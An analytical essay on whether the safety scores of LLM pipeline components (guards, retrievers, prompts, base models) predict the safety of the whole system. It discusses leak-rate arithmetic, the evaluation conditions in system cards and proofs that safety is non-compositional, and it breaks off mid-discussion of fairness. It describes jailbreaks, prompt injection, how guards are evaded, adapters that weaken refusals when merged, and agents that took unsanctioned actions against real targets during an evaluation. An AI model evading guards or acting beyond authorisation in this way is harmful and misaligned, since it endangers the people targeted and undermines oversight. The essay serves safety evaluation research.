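# Whether the safety scores of its components predict the safety of a language-model pipeline

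## Pipelines, their components and the scores reported for them

Most applications built on a large language model have other components too. A company that wants a support assistant takes a base model from one supplier, adds a search component that looks up documents, writes a set of standing instructions, and puts one or more filters around the whole. The result is a pipeline, a system that turns a user's request into an answer by sending it through its components in a fixed order. The components often have different makers, and many come with their own safety figure, such as the share of harmful questions that the model refuses or the share of harmful messages that a filter catches. A safety figure measured on one component alone is a component score, and the same kind of figure measured on the whole pipeline, from request to answer, is a system score.

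Component scores take little work to obtain, and a deployer can read them before the pipeline exists. System scores take more work, because somebody has to build the pipeline, test it, and test it again whenever a part changes. Component scores would save deployers work if they predicted system scores. Whether they do depends largely on what each score measures, which is easiest to see by following a request through the pipeline.

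### The path of one request

In an application that answers questions from a collection of documents, an input guard first checks the user's question and may block it. (A guard is a classifier or rule set outside the base model that blocks requests, answers or actions.) If the question passes, a retriever fetches the k documents that match it best. A template then joins the deployer's instruction, the documents and the question into one long input, and the base model writes an answer from it. Finally, an output guard checks the answer, usually alongside the question, and either lets it through or replaces it.

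The usual name for the middle of this sequence is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write it as

$$r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q)$$

where q is the request, D_k the k documents, i the instruction, G the model and r its response. The sign ⊕ stands for the template that joins the pieces. Without a retriever the expression shrinks to G(i′ ⊕ q), with a different instruction i′, since nobody tells a model to use documents that it does not have. So a test with retrieval and a test without it differ in two respects, the documents and the instruction.

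For the last step, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, give the output distribution of a model with a guard behind it. The model produces the answer y to the request q with probability p(y | q). The guard passes that answer with probability p(pass | q, y), and otherwise the user gets a stock refusal. For any answer y other than the stock refusal, then,

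$$P(\text{user receives } y) = p(y \mid q) \times p(\text{pass} \mid q, y)$$

and all the remaining probability goes to the refusal. It is a short step from here to the whole pipeline. Add an input guard that passes the request with probability a(q), put the instruction and the documents back in, and sum over the harmful answers only:

$$\ell(q) = a(q) \sum_{y \text{ harmful}} p(y \mid i, D_k, q) \times p(\text{pass} \mid q, y)$$

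The main system score is the pipeline's leak rate, which is the chance that a harmful request gets a harmful answer, averaged over harmful requests. The corresponding score for a single guard is its miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that it fails to block. The opposite error is a false refusal, in which a harmless request gets no answer, whether a guard or the base model stopped it.

The multiplication in the formula is valid because it applies to one request and one answer at a time. Published scores are averages over test sets, and multiplying averages requires further assumptions.

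### What the component scores measure

The most familiar safety score is the base model's. Testers send the model harmful questions on their own and count the refusals or the unsafe answers. An and colleagues used 5,592 undisguised questions from nine datasets, covering 16 categories of risk. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave an unsafe answer 0.3% of the time, or about 17 times. Other test sets are deliberately harder. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the kind of document in which a developer publishes its tests of a new model, the main safety questions come from cases that existing models were not yet handling well, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

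A retriever's safety score describes the documents it fetches. An and colleagues split English Wikipedia into about 20 million paragraphs and used BM25, a standard retriever that matches words, to fetch five paragraphs for each harmful question. For 5.3% of the questions, at least one of the five contained a harmful answer. This figure applies to the sets of five paragraphs that one retriever fetched for one list of harmful questions, not to Wikipedia as a whole. It would change with a different list or a different number of paragraphs per question.

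A template has no behaviour by itself, so its score has to be the difference between two runs of the same model on the same questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 94.67% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless through the API without a system prompt. The figure was 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt with safety instructions precedes the request. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. Fable 5.1 ranked last of five Claude models without the system prompt and second of four with it, 0.01 of a percentage point behind the first. Some changes of wording have less effect. An and colleagues found nearly the same share of unsafe answers whether the instruction confined the model to the documents or also allowed it to use its own knowledge.

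Measuring a guard's performance takes two numbers, recall and the false-positive rate. A typical classifier guard computes a score for each text, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which the guard blocks. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it blocks, so the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a guard that blocked everything would have perfect recall. A fair comparison of two guards therefore requires setting their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate, perhaps 1%, before comparing recall. Even at 1%, most of the requests a guard blocks can be harmless. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a guard with 90% recall at that setting blocks 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones.

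Many published guard scores do not come in this form. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger of its two guard models an F1 score of 82.9% on OpenAI's own moderation set and 79.3% on the ToxicChat test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of blocked texts that are harmful. A guard with an F1 of 82.9% could miss anywhere from none to 29% of the harmful texts. Anthropic does report recall for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity guards, which reach the maximum score on the test. However, it measures wrongly blocked defensive work on a separate sample of traffic to older models, in which a language model decided which sessions were purely defensive.

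People also test guards by trying to break them. The main measures in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study of Anthropic-style guards, are the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities and the shortest time they needed to find one, over more than 1,700 hours of work.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports robustness as a discovery rate. This measure suits a guard that faces determined attackers, but there is no obvious way to convert it into a miss rate.

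### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Nearly all of these figures depend on an automated judge, a model outside the pipeline that decides whether each answer is harmful. Testers use a judge because they have thousands of answers to label. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which deployers also use as a guard. Like a guard, a judge sometimes flags safe answers and misses harmful ones, and these errors matter a great deal when the reported rate is low. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 300 could produce all of Llama-3-8B's 0.3%.

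An and colleagues trusted Llama Guard 2 less on documents because it had been trained mostly on responses. They added Llama-3-70B as a second judge and counted a document as harmful only if both models flagged it. They checked a sample by hand and were satisfied that this worked. Still, requiring both models to flag a document will tend to miss more harmful documents than requiring only one, so the 5.3% may be too low.

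Choosing a judge is harder when the pipeline contains a guard. Alfarra and colleagues used the smaller version of Llama Guard 3 as the guard and the larger version as the judge. If the two miss the same kinds of harmful answer, as they probably do to some extent, the judge is likely to label the harmful answers that get past the guard as safe, and the system score would overstate the pipeline's safety.

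Evaluators also choose how strictly to grade. Anthropic describes its grading of responses to harmful requests as deliberately conservative. When Fable 5.1 was tested without a system prompt, many of the responses that lowered its score discouraged drug use but counted as failures because they included procedural detail.

### One model, several systems

An early public exercise revealed the difference between a model and a system more or less by accident. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. OLMo ran together with WildGuard, a separately published guard for requests and answers, and most of the reports concerned the filtering. While reviewing them, the organisers discovered that when WildGuard flagged something, the software prompted OLMo again with added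 instructions to refuse (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). In the notation above, a second draw from the model had replaced the stock refusal, and nothing guaranteed that OLMo would refuse.

This setting made the combination of OLMo and WildGuard easier to jailbreak (to prompt into bypassing its safeguards) than the organisers had expected. The participants could not see the setting, and a score for either component alone would not have revealed it, because it was part of the connection between them. McGregor and colleagues concluded that documentation has to report the performance of the whole system.

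On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but different restrictions. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its guards block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users under looser restrictions. The cybersecurity guard has two stages. A probe screens the model's internal activations on all traffic, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers the blocked requests.

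Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on a Firefox test with safeguards off. Anthropic gives no cyber capability results for Fable 5.1 because the safeguards were triggered so consistently across these tests that it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8.

The handover to an older model complicates other scores. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, the reported success rate for attacks on Fable 5.1 in coding tasks was 9.26%. But Opus 4.8, the older model, served 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The 9.26% is therefore a fair description of the pipeline, but not of Fable 5.1 itself. Adding a guard against injections reduced the success rate to 2.05%.

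In *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the announcement of the previous pair, Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. For the 5.1 pair, it also ran part of its automated behavioural audit with guards and handovers in place. Fable 5.1 as deployed came out slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic notes that the older models are also less able to help a wrongdoer. The same inference would have been roughly right for the 5.1 pair, but it would not have shown that the deployed system was less aligned.

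### Safeguards on, safeguards off

Even the name of a product does not settle which configuration a score describes, a configuration being one full set of choices for a pipeline. Anthropic's card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none, and in the audit with guards it ran with every classifier except the cyber ones. The conditions in the two system cards of September 2026 vary from test to test:

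| Test | Developer | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability, Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Off |
| Single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Production guards off; with and without a system prompt |
| Outside attempts to obtain cyber help, Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | On |
| Prompt injection in coding, Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Blocking guards on; injection guard on and off |
| Challenging prompts and jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Production safeguards off |
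| Users under 18, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Age protections on |

Testing with safeguards off is useful because it shows a developer how the model behaves if a guard fails. OpenAI states that its jailbreak section covers only one layer of protection. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers both the capabilities of models and the state of their safeguards.

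In a cyber evaluation that began in July 2026, UK AISI disabled the cyber classifiers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI says was done to measure the underlying model. UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from Sol. Because Sol's cyber classifiers were off, its two actions do not show how often it would have done the same with them running.

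Sometimes a comparison states the test condition for only one of the models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra did so 0% of the time. Astra was probably also tested without safeguards, but if it was not, the two percentages compare a model alone with a system that includes them.

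## What it means for safety scores to compose

Even if every published score stated its test conditions, a deployer would still have to decide what to infer about a pipeline from its components' scores. The strongest inference is that they determine the system score exactly, so the deployer could calculate the pipeline's leak rate from them. A weaker inference is that they bound it, for instance that the pipeline's leak rate is no higher than its best guard's miss rate. People also use component scores only to rank systems, expecting a pipeline with a better-scoring guard to be safer without knowing by how much.

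If the exact claim were true of every pipeline, the bound and the ranking would follow from it, but either of those can hold without the other. If one pipeline leaks at most 10% and another at most 12%, the first could still leak more. Scores that rank every pipeline correctly could still all be off by a factor of ten. So an experiment in which the product of the component scores is far from the measured leak rate refutes the exact claim, but the bound or the ranking may still hold.

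### The leak rate as a chain of conditional rates

Pick a harmful request at random from those that a pipeline will receive. It leaks if the input guard passes it (A), the model then answers it harmfully (H) and the output guard misses that answer (B). By the chain rule of probability, the leak rate is

$$L = P(A) \times P(H \mid A) \times P(B \mid A, H)$$

This identity follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it holds for any pipeline that takes a request through these three steps once, however good or bad the components are. But it uses conditional rates, which are measured only on inputs where something else has already happened. For example, P(H | A) is the share of harmful answers among the requests that got past the input guard. A component score is a marginal rate, measured on all the inputs in a test set, and each component usually has its own test set.

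Pipelines whose components have identical safety scores can leak at very different rates, depending on whether the components fail on the same requests. Suppose that 1,000 harmful requests arrive and the input guard passes 100 of them. The model, tested alone on the same 1,000, answers 50 harmfully, and the output guard misses 10% of harmful answers. Multiplying 10%, 5% and 10% gives an estimated leak rate of 0.05%, or one leak in 2,000 harmful requests. But all 50 of the requests that the model answers harmfully might be among the 100 that the guard passes, perhaps because the same unusual wording keeps both from detecting the intent. The model then answers half of the requests that reach it harmfully, and the leak rate is 0.5%, ten times the estimate. If none of the 50 is among the 100, nothing leaks.

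### Four premises behind the multiplication

The product of the component scores equals L if each score equals the factor it replaces. Four premises together guarantee that each score does.

The transfer premise is that testers scored each component on inputs like those the pipeline will give it. Without this premise, a guard's miss rate on a benchmark cannot stand in for P(A). Guard scores vary a lot between test sets, so a deployer who sees only one score could misjudge the guard. In a comparison on five sets of model responses, *RealGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score for Llama Guard 3-8B of 90.41% on one set and 44.85% on another. Some of the gap may come from differences in the share of harmful texts, since a smaller share lowers precision, and therefore F1, even if the guard's error rates on harmful and harmless texts stay the same.

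More careful statistics help only within the test distribution. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to choose a guard's prompt so that the guard's miss rate stays below a user-set level, with a certificate that holds for finite samples. The certificate does not cover changes in the kind of input or attackers who adapt to the guard, and the guard itself may well cause the inputs to change. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for system-level AI evaluation, starts its misuse chain one step earlier, with the probability that somebody makes an attempt, and notes that this probability changes with the system and its controls.

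A more basic requirement is that the pipeline uses the same component that the testers scored. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies and finds that none of the 13 fully documents the link between the model it evaluated and the model it serves. This gap doesn't show that the models differ, but outsiders have no way to check whether they do.

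The non-interference premise is that adding or changing one component leaves the behaviour of the others unchanged. It allows a model's score in isolation to describe the same model inside a pipeline. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that act through software tools), tested two defences on six models. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points and lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3. Adding a guardrail raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 7.7 points and GPT-5.2 Pro's by 2.8. The guardrail's uneven effect could occur without interference, because a guardrail that catches a fixed share of errors adds more points for a model that makes more of them. The instructions, however, work only by changing what the model does, so they have no score apart from a particular model.

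Retrieved documents could fall under either of these premises. One can say that the retriever changed the model's behaviour, or that testers used the wrong inputs when they scored the model without documents. Either way, the remedy is to score the model with the template and the documents in place.

Under the independence premise, components fail independently of one another. P(H | A) then equals P(H), and the output guard's miss rate is the same for the harmful answers that reach it as for harmful answers in general. This is a stronger condition than it may appear. Two guards can come from different makers and share no code, so that on any single request a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Their average miss rates still won't multiply if some requests are hard for both. Suppose that both guards catch every request in the easy half of the traffic and each misses 20% of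 the hard half. Each has a miss rate of 10%, and multiplication predicts that 1% of requests will get past both. The true figure is 4% of the hard half, or 2% overall. (The general formula, which uses the correlation between the guards, comes in a later section.)

Some requests may be hard for every guard. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) considers attackers who can copy an authorised user's request, stated purpose and answers to any access questions. A safeguard that relies only on this evidence cannot treat the two differently. The paper derives a worst-case minimum for how much help such attackers get as long as useful answers remain available. Adding guards that rely on the same kind of evidence would not lower this minimum, but requiring a credential that is difficult to copy might.

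Components can also share a weakness in the policy they enforce. In a small pilot with 109 retained records, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) compares a guard alone with a composition of defences. In both configurations, the remaining harm came from the same scenario, in which sensitive data left through a channel that the policy allowed for status updates.

The same-failure premise requires all the scores to count the same event as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares several ways of scoring responses to attacks. One scorer counts a success whenever a response contains none of 37 refusal phrases. OpenAI's moderation tool checks for toxic language, and it flagged only 3 of 1,040 responses to one automated attack. None of those three was among the 48 responses that the study labelled as successful, most of which gave harmful instructions without toxic wording. A tool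 like this could have excellent recall on toxic messages and still miss nearly every leak when used as a pipeline's output guard.

Even when two scorers agree about a response, they may count in different units. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that evaluators distinguish responses that merely don't refuse from those that give useful harmful help, and state whether a success rate is the share of responses that succeeded or the share of goals for which at least one response did. If 1% of responses are harmful and a user makes 100 independent attempts at the same goal, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63%. Multiplying a model's rate per goal by a guard's miss rate per response therefore gives a number with no clear meaning.

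The four premises are sufficient for multiplication to give the right answer, but they aren't necessary, because errors can cancel. For example, a guard might do worse on real traffic than on its benchmark while the model does better. Finding out whether the errors cancel in a particular pipeline requires measuring its leak rate, after which the deployer no longer needs to multiply.

### Bounds that need no independence

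Some conclusions survive without the independence premise. Call a guard a pure filter if it either passes its input on unchanged or stops it for good. Let n pure filters read the same harmful inputs, with miss rates m₁ to mₙ on those inputs. An input gets past the whole stack only if every filter misses it, so the joint miss rate cannot be larger than the smallest individual one. For the lower limit, count what the filters catch. Together they catch at most the sum of their separate recalls, which is n minus the sum of the miss rates, and everything else gets through. Therefore

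$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i - (n-1)\right) \le P(\text{all miss}) \le \min_i m_i$$

If three guards each miss 10% of harmful inputs, the share that all three miss can be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The lower limit is 0 because the sum of the miss rates, 0.3, minus 2 is negative. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, each guard misses 1,000. If they all miss the same 1,000, the second and third guards catch none of them, and all 1,000 get through. If no request is missed by all three, none gets through. If the misses are independent, multiplying the rates gives 0.1%, or 10 requests. Narrowing the range requires knowing something about how the misses overlap.

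The lower limit matters only when the guards are poor. For example, three guards that each miss 80% of harmful inputs must together let through at least 40% of them.

False refusals are easier to predict than misses. A harmless request is refused if any one guard blocks it, so three guards that each have a 1% false-positive rate on the same traffic will together block between 1% and 3% of harmless requests, or 2.97% if their errors are independent. The component scores therefore determine the system's false-refusal rate to within a factor of three, whereas they are consistent with any miss rate from 0% to 10%.

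The same arithmetic applies to harm when one failure is enough to cause it. Engineers call this a series system, and they call a system that fails only if every part fails a parallel system. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) examines catalogues of tools for agents, in which the manifests describing the tools come from many independent sources. If each of S sources makes a dangerous error with probability p, independently of the others, the catalogue is vulnerable with probability 1 − (1 − p)^S. With an error rate of 10% and 20 sources, that is 88%. The paper presents this as a point about reporting units, not as a new effect. It criticizes evaluations for publishing the share of individual attacks blocked, which is a component rate, as if the system were parallel.

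Many real components are not pure filters. The base model writes new text, and the retriever and the template change what the model receives. A guard is not a pure filter if it removes part of an answer and passes the rest, or if its flag leads to a second prompt, as in the DEF CON exercise, or to another model, as with Fable 5.1. In the last two cases, the second answer could be harmful, so a blocked request can still produce a leak, and the leak rate can exceed the guard's miss rate.

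If the guards only block, the bound extends to the whole pipeline. Its leak rate can't exceed the model's own rate of harmful answers on the same requests, with the same template and documents. A test with the guards off therefore gives a ceiling, and the pipeline's actual rate may be far lower. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) reports that nearly every jailbreak technique in its study could be detected by at least one filter, and suggests that earlier work may have overestimated how well these techniques succeed in practice. But a deployer runs particular filters, which may not include one that detects a given technique. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* says that most companies publish tests from either before or after mitigation, and argues that they should publish both. Readers would then know the ceiling and how far below it the system came out.

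### Whether scores at least rank systems

Leaderboards are useful to deployers only if the ranking claim is roughly true. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, partnered with NVIDIA on a comparison that ranks guards by their average F1 on three open datasets. An average like this can hide reversals in rank between datasets. In *RealGuard*'s results, Roblox Guard 1.0 beats Llama Guard 3-8B by 70.46% to 44.85% on the SafeRLHF set but loses by 86.86% to 90.41% on XSTest responses. The mix of harmful and harmless texts in each set might explain some of the reversal, because a guard that blocks more readily does better when more texts are harmful.

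Ranking guards by score can fail to predict which pipeline is safer, even when the guards were tested on the same requests. In the earlier example, the model would answer 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests harmfully. One input guard misses 100 of the 1,000, including 40 of those 50. Another misses 120, including only 5 of the 50. The first guard has the better score, but its pipeline lets 40 harmful answers through while the second guard's pipeline lets 5 through, and both results are within the bounds.

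Something similar happens in multi-agent systems, where an attack on one agent has to pass through others before it affects the task. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) measures both the rate of local breaches and how often they lead to harm by the end of the task. It finds that harm was sometimes minor when the breach rate was high and serious when the rate was low, and it calls a local breach "a weak predictor of long-horizon harm". The agents' underlying model affected how much of a breach they corrected before it did damage.

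Some kinds of error leave rankings unchanged. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* reports that the choice of judge affects a model's absolute score more than it affects a direct comparison of two models in the same fixed setup, since a strict judge may lower both scores by similar amounts. The choice of auditor, the model that probes the system for bad behaviour, matters more and can change how two models compare. So a ranking is probably more reliable than an exact score when the error is common to both systems, but this advantage doesn't extend to errors that depend on which components are combined.

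### Better scores and safer systems

In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and Yu argued that better safeguard scores do not establish a safer deployed system. The chain rule explains how this can happen. Suppose a new version of a guard lowers its miss rate from 10% to 5%. If the model would have refused all the newly blocked requests anyway, the leak rate does not change. It could even rise if the new version also misses a few requests that the old one caught and the model answers them. The leak rate cannot rise if the guard is a pure filter and the new version blocks everything the old one did. But the developer would have to compare the two versions request by request to establish that, because a lower miss rate is not enough.

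They also argue that safety is harder to show than harm. A single harmful answer that reaches a user proves that a pipeline can leak, but a run of blocked requests can only set an upper limit on the estimated leak rate, and that limit depends on the number of independent tests. For example, in *False Floors* (2026), no attack succeeded in 130 episodes under four policy settings. If the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 0 to 2.8%. But they were repeated runs over only two pairings of a domain and a harm, and just 10 were informative, which raises the upper limit to 30.8%.

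Testing can still provide evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the largest factor by which one result can change a person's belief under a fixed testing budget, and finds that above a certain harm rate a modest benchmark is enough to certify a category of harm to a stated standard. By a standard rule of thumb, if n independent tests produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. About 30 clean tests would be enough to rule out a leak rate above 10% for the three guards, while showing that it is below the 0.1% given by multiplication would take about 3,000. *R-BED* recommends recording the remaining risk of a specified configuration as an upper bound or an explicit abstention, never as an implicit zero.

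### The case for component scores

Component scores are still useful, partly because they require fewer tests. A deployer choosing among five models and ten guards needs 15 component tests, against 50 tests for all the pairs. The scores can also be reused as long as the component stays the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might test account bans separately from the other safeguards. In the main evaluation, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) looks for jailbreaks without facing bans, because constant bans would take up its time and make the results more volatile. A separate team then measures how hard it is to get past the identity checks that make a ban effective. This second evaluation is needed only once for a given set of checks, and existing studies may already contain the answer.

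The developer then adds the time an attacker would lose to bans to the time the main red team needed. The safety case still combines component results, but it adds times, whereas the earlier examples multiplied rates. It also relies on its own assumptions, for instance that an attacker looking for jailbreaks loses as much time to each ban as the second evaluation suggests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* sketches a coarser method that combines results from across the whole set of safeguards into a composite "safeguard level". Assigning a level requires less precise scores than calculating an exact rate, but somebody still has to justify the rule for combining them.

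Component scores are probably most useful for finding faults. An engineer can't tell from a leak rate of 2% what to repair. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the standard jailbreak success rate, which merges several causes of failure into one number, and propose a statistical model to separate them. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) likewise focuses on which defences fail and why, rather than which attacks work, and divides a model's safeguards into four checkpoints by when they act and what they detect.

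Measuring components separately can also correct a mistaken reading of a system's score. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tests safeguards on biology assistants, where the same information can serve research or misuse. Two of the access paths it tested to a Claude Opus model appeared to distinguish harmful from harmless requests well. Each path included a downstream controller, which could have seemed responsible for the result. A later breakdown attributed 55.3 points to the model provider's own filtering, and −4.3 and 0.0 points to the two controllers. The paper concludes that evaluations should cover the whole deployed path rather than the named controller. Without the breakdown, a deployer might have kept both controllers, or moved one to another provider's model and expected it to work there.

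## Proofs that safety composes and proofs that it does not

Instead of a predicted leak rate, a deployer might settle for a simpler guarantee that a pipeline is safe if every component is safe on its own. Computer scientists call a property compositional if the whole has it whenever all the parts do. Two papers from 2026 prove that safety, as they define it, is not compositional. Some other properties are, and the proofs of both kinds of result are short enough to show why they differ.

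### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models an AI system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules by which some capabilities make others available. A rule can require several capabilities at once. In the paper's running example, an agent can book a flight only once it has compared prices and checked the visa requirements. An agent's closure is the set of capabilities it starts with, plus all those it can gain by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. The agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

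The smallest counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and a single rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot use the rule, so its closure contains just that one capability and it is safe. Together, the two agents have both capabilities, so the rule applies and the closure becomes {u₁, u₂, f}. For instance, u₁ could be reading private customer records, u₂ sending messages outside the company, and f leaking the records.

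An ordinary graph of pairwise links cannot represent this. An arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second, so an arrow from either u₁ or u₂ to f would make the agent with that capability unsafe by itself. With neither arrow, the two agents look safe together. Spera acknowledges that an engineer could add an artificial node for "u₁ and u₂", but that node would not be a capability of the system.

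The trouble with pairwise links is separate from how many components to test at once. Testing the two agents together would reveal the problem, but if a rule needs three capabilities and three agents hold one each, no test of two agents will reveal it.

Checking a whole system is easy when the rules are known, because computing a closure takes time proportional to the size of the rule set. But nobody has a complete list of the rules for a pipeline built around a language model.

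### Why no list of approved parts is enough

Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no list of approved components can determine exactly which ones are safe together. Such a list would let a deployer avoid testing combinations. Their proof uses agents that exchange numbers. A sender αᵢ sends the number i and stops. A receiver βⱼ runs a dangerous program if it receives the number j, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, because senders never run a program and a receiver without a partner receives nothing. A sender and a receiver are unsafe together only if their numbers match.

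Suppose there were a list of agents such that a pair is safe if and only if both members are on it. Since α₁ and β₂ are safe together, both must be on the list. So must α₂ and β₁, which are also safe together. But then α₁ and β₁ are both on the list, even though they are unsafe together. So no such list can exist, however carefully the agents are tested.

The same swap rules out a scoring system in which each component has a risk score and a pair is safe exactly when its two scores add up to no more than some limit. The two mismatched pairs are safe, so their four scores total at most twice the limit. The two matched pairs have the same four scores but are unsafe, so the total must also be more than twice the limit, which is a contradiction. Multiplying positive scores instead of adding them doesn't help, because logarithms turn the products into sums.

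An over-cautious list could still avoid approving any unsafe pair. A list containing only senders would do this, but it would exclude every receiver, including those in safe pairs. Similarly, keeping u₂ out of every agent would prevent the failure in Spera's example. In general, if every component stays within one fixed set of capabilities that is safe as a whole, so does any combination of them. Spera's claim that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design" is therefore too strong. Restricting the components can prevent it, though this also rules out some useful and safe combinations.

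Franco and Gershenson also give a case in which a perfect monitor on each agent would not help. One agent runs the first half of a forbidden computation and sends the result to another, which runs the second half. Neither half is forbidden by itself, so a monitor that sees only one agent has nothing to block. A monitor that read both agents' histories could in principle recognize that the halves form a forbidden computation, but the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own monitor.

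### How much the two proofs establish

Both proofs refute a claim about all systems, which takes only one counterexample, so they don't show how often real pipelines fail. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two benchmarks contained at least one joint dependency, meaning a step that needs several earlier results at once, such as the flight booking. But Spera says this figure does not show that any production safety incident occurred. Franco and Gershenson compare their senders and receivers to a hacking incident in which around 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The resemblance is suggestive, but they did not examine how those agents would have behaved alone. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) shows that the effect can occur in real language models, using purpose-built adapters (small sets of add-on weights) that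 appeared harmless individually but weakened refusals when merged.

The proofs also concern what a system can reach, not how often it reaches it. A pipeline that leaks on one harmful request in 10,000 counts as unsafe, and so does one that leaks on half of them. Most components that deployers use are also unsafe by this standard, including Llama-3-8B, which gives unsafe answers 0.3% of the time. The proofs assume that each component is perfectly safe in isolation, which is rarely true of real components, so they are little help in predicting whether low failure rates in the components lead to a low failure rate in the pipeline.

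Spera's model is also limited for pipelines with guards because it describes what components enable each other to do but not what they prevent. In the model, adding a capability can never make a system safer, whereas a guard is useful because adding it can.

The three-capability counterexample is a logical "and", and security engineers have known for decades that two harmless permissions can add up to a harmful one, so one could object that it is mathematically trivial. Spera concedes nearly all of this, acknowledging that the phenomenon is already known in logic programming and other fields and that the counterexample is minimal on purpose. Spera replies that the simplicity is a strength, since it shows that the failure requires nothing elaborate, and that the paper's contribution is in the consequences for AI agents and the auditing methods built on the model.

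The reply is reasonable for the main theorem, but the additional results deserve more caution because the three-capability example contradicts one of them, a theorem that new additions yield diminishing returns in the number of capabilities gained. Starting from nothing, u₁ alone adds one capability and u₂ alone adds one, but together they add three. The paper's performance guarantee for a greedy method of acquiring capabilities depends on the diminishing-returns theorem.

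### Privacy losses add up, but fairness can fail

Differential privacy is a property that does compose. It applies to releases of statistics with random noise added, and it limits how much one person's data can affect what is released. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A release mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

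$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose a statistics office makes two releases from the same data, with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂ and fresh noise each time. By the same chain rule as for the leak rate, the probability of any pair of outputs is a product of two factors, one per release. Replacing D with D′ changes the first by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by a factor of at most e^ε₂. The product therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂), so the losses add. Ten releases with ε = 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, so one person's record can change the probability of any combined result by a factor of at most about 2.7.

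The argument works because the definition limits the second factor for every dataset, whatever the first release was. A component score is an average over a test set and sets no such limit. A guard could in principle have a comparable guarantee if it made a fresh random decision each time and missed each harmful text with a probability of at most 10%. Its conditional miss rate could then never exceed 10%, and three such guards in a row would let through at most 0.1% of harmful texts. But a typical classifier guard with a fixed threshold gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same text. Its probability of missing any particular harmful text is either 0 or 1, so its worst-case miss probability is 1 unless it catches every harmful text.

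Individual fairness is a definition of fairness similar in form to differential privacy. For each task, a metric measures how different two people are for the purposes of that task, and their chances of a positive outcome may differ by no more than that amount. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that classifiers which are fair in this sense can form an unfair system when they compete for the same person.

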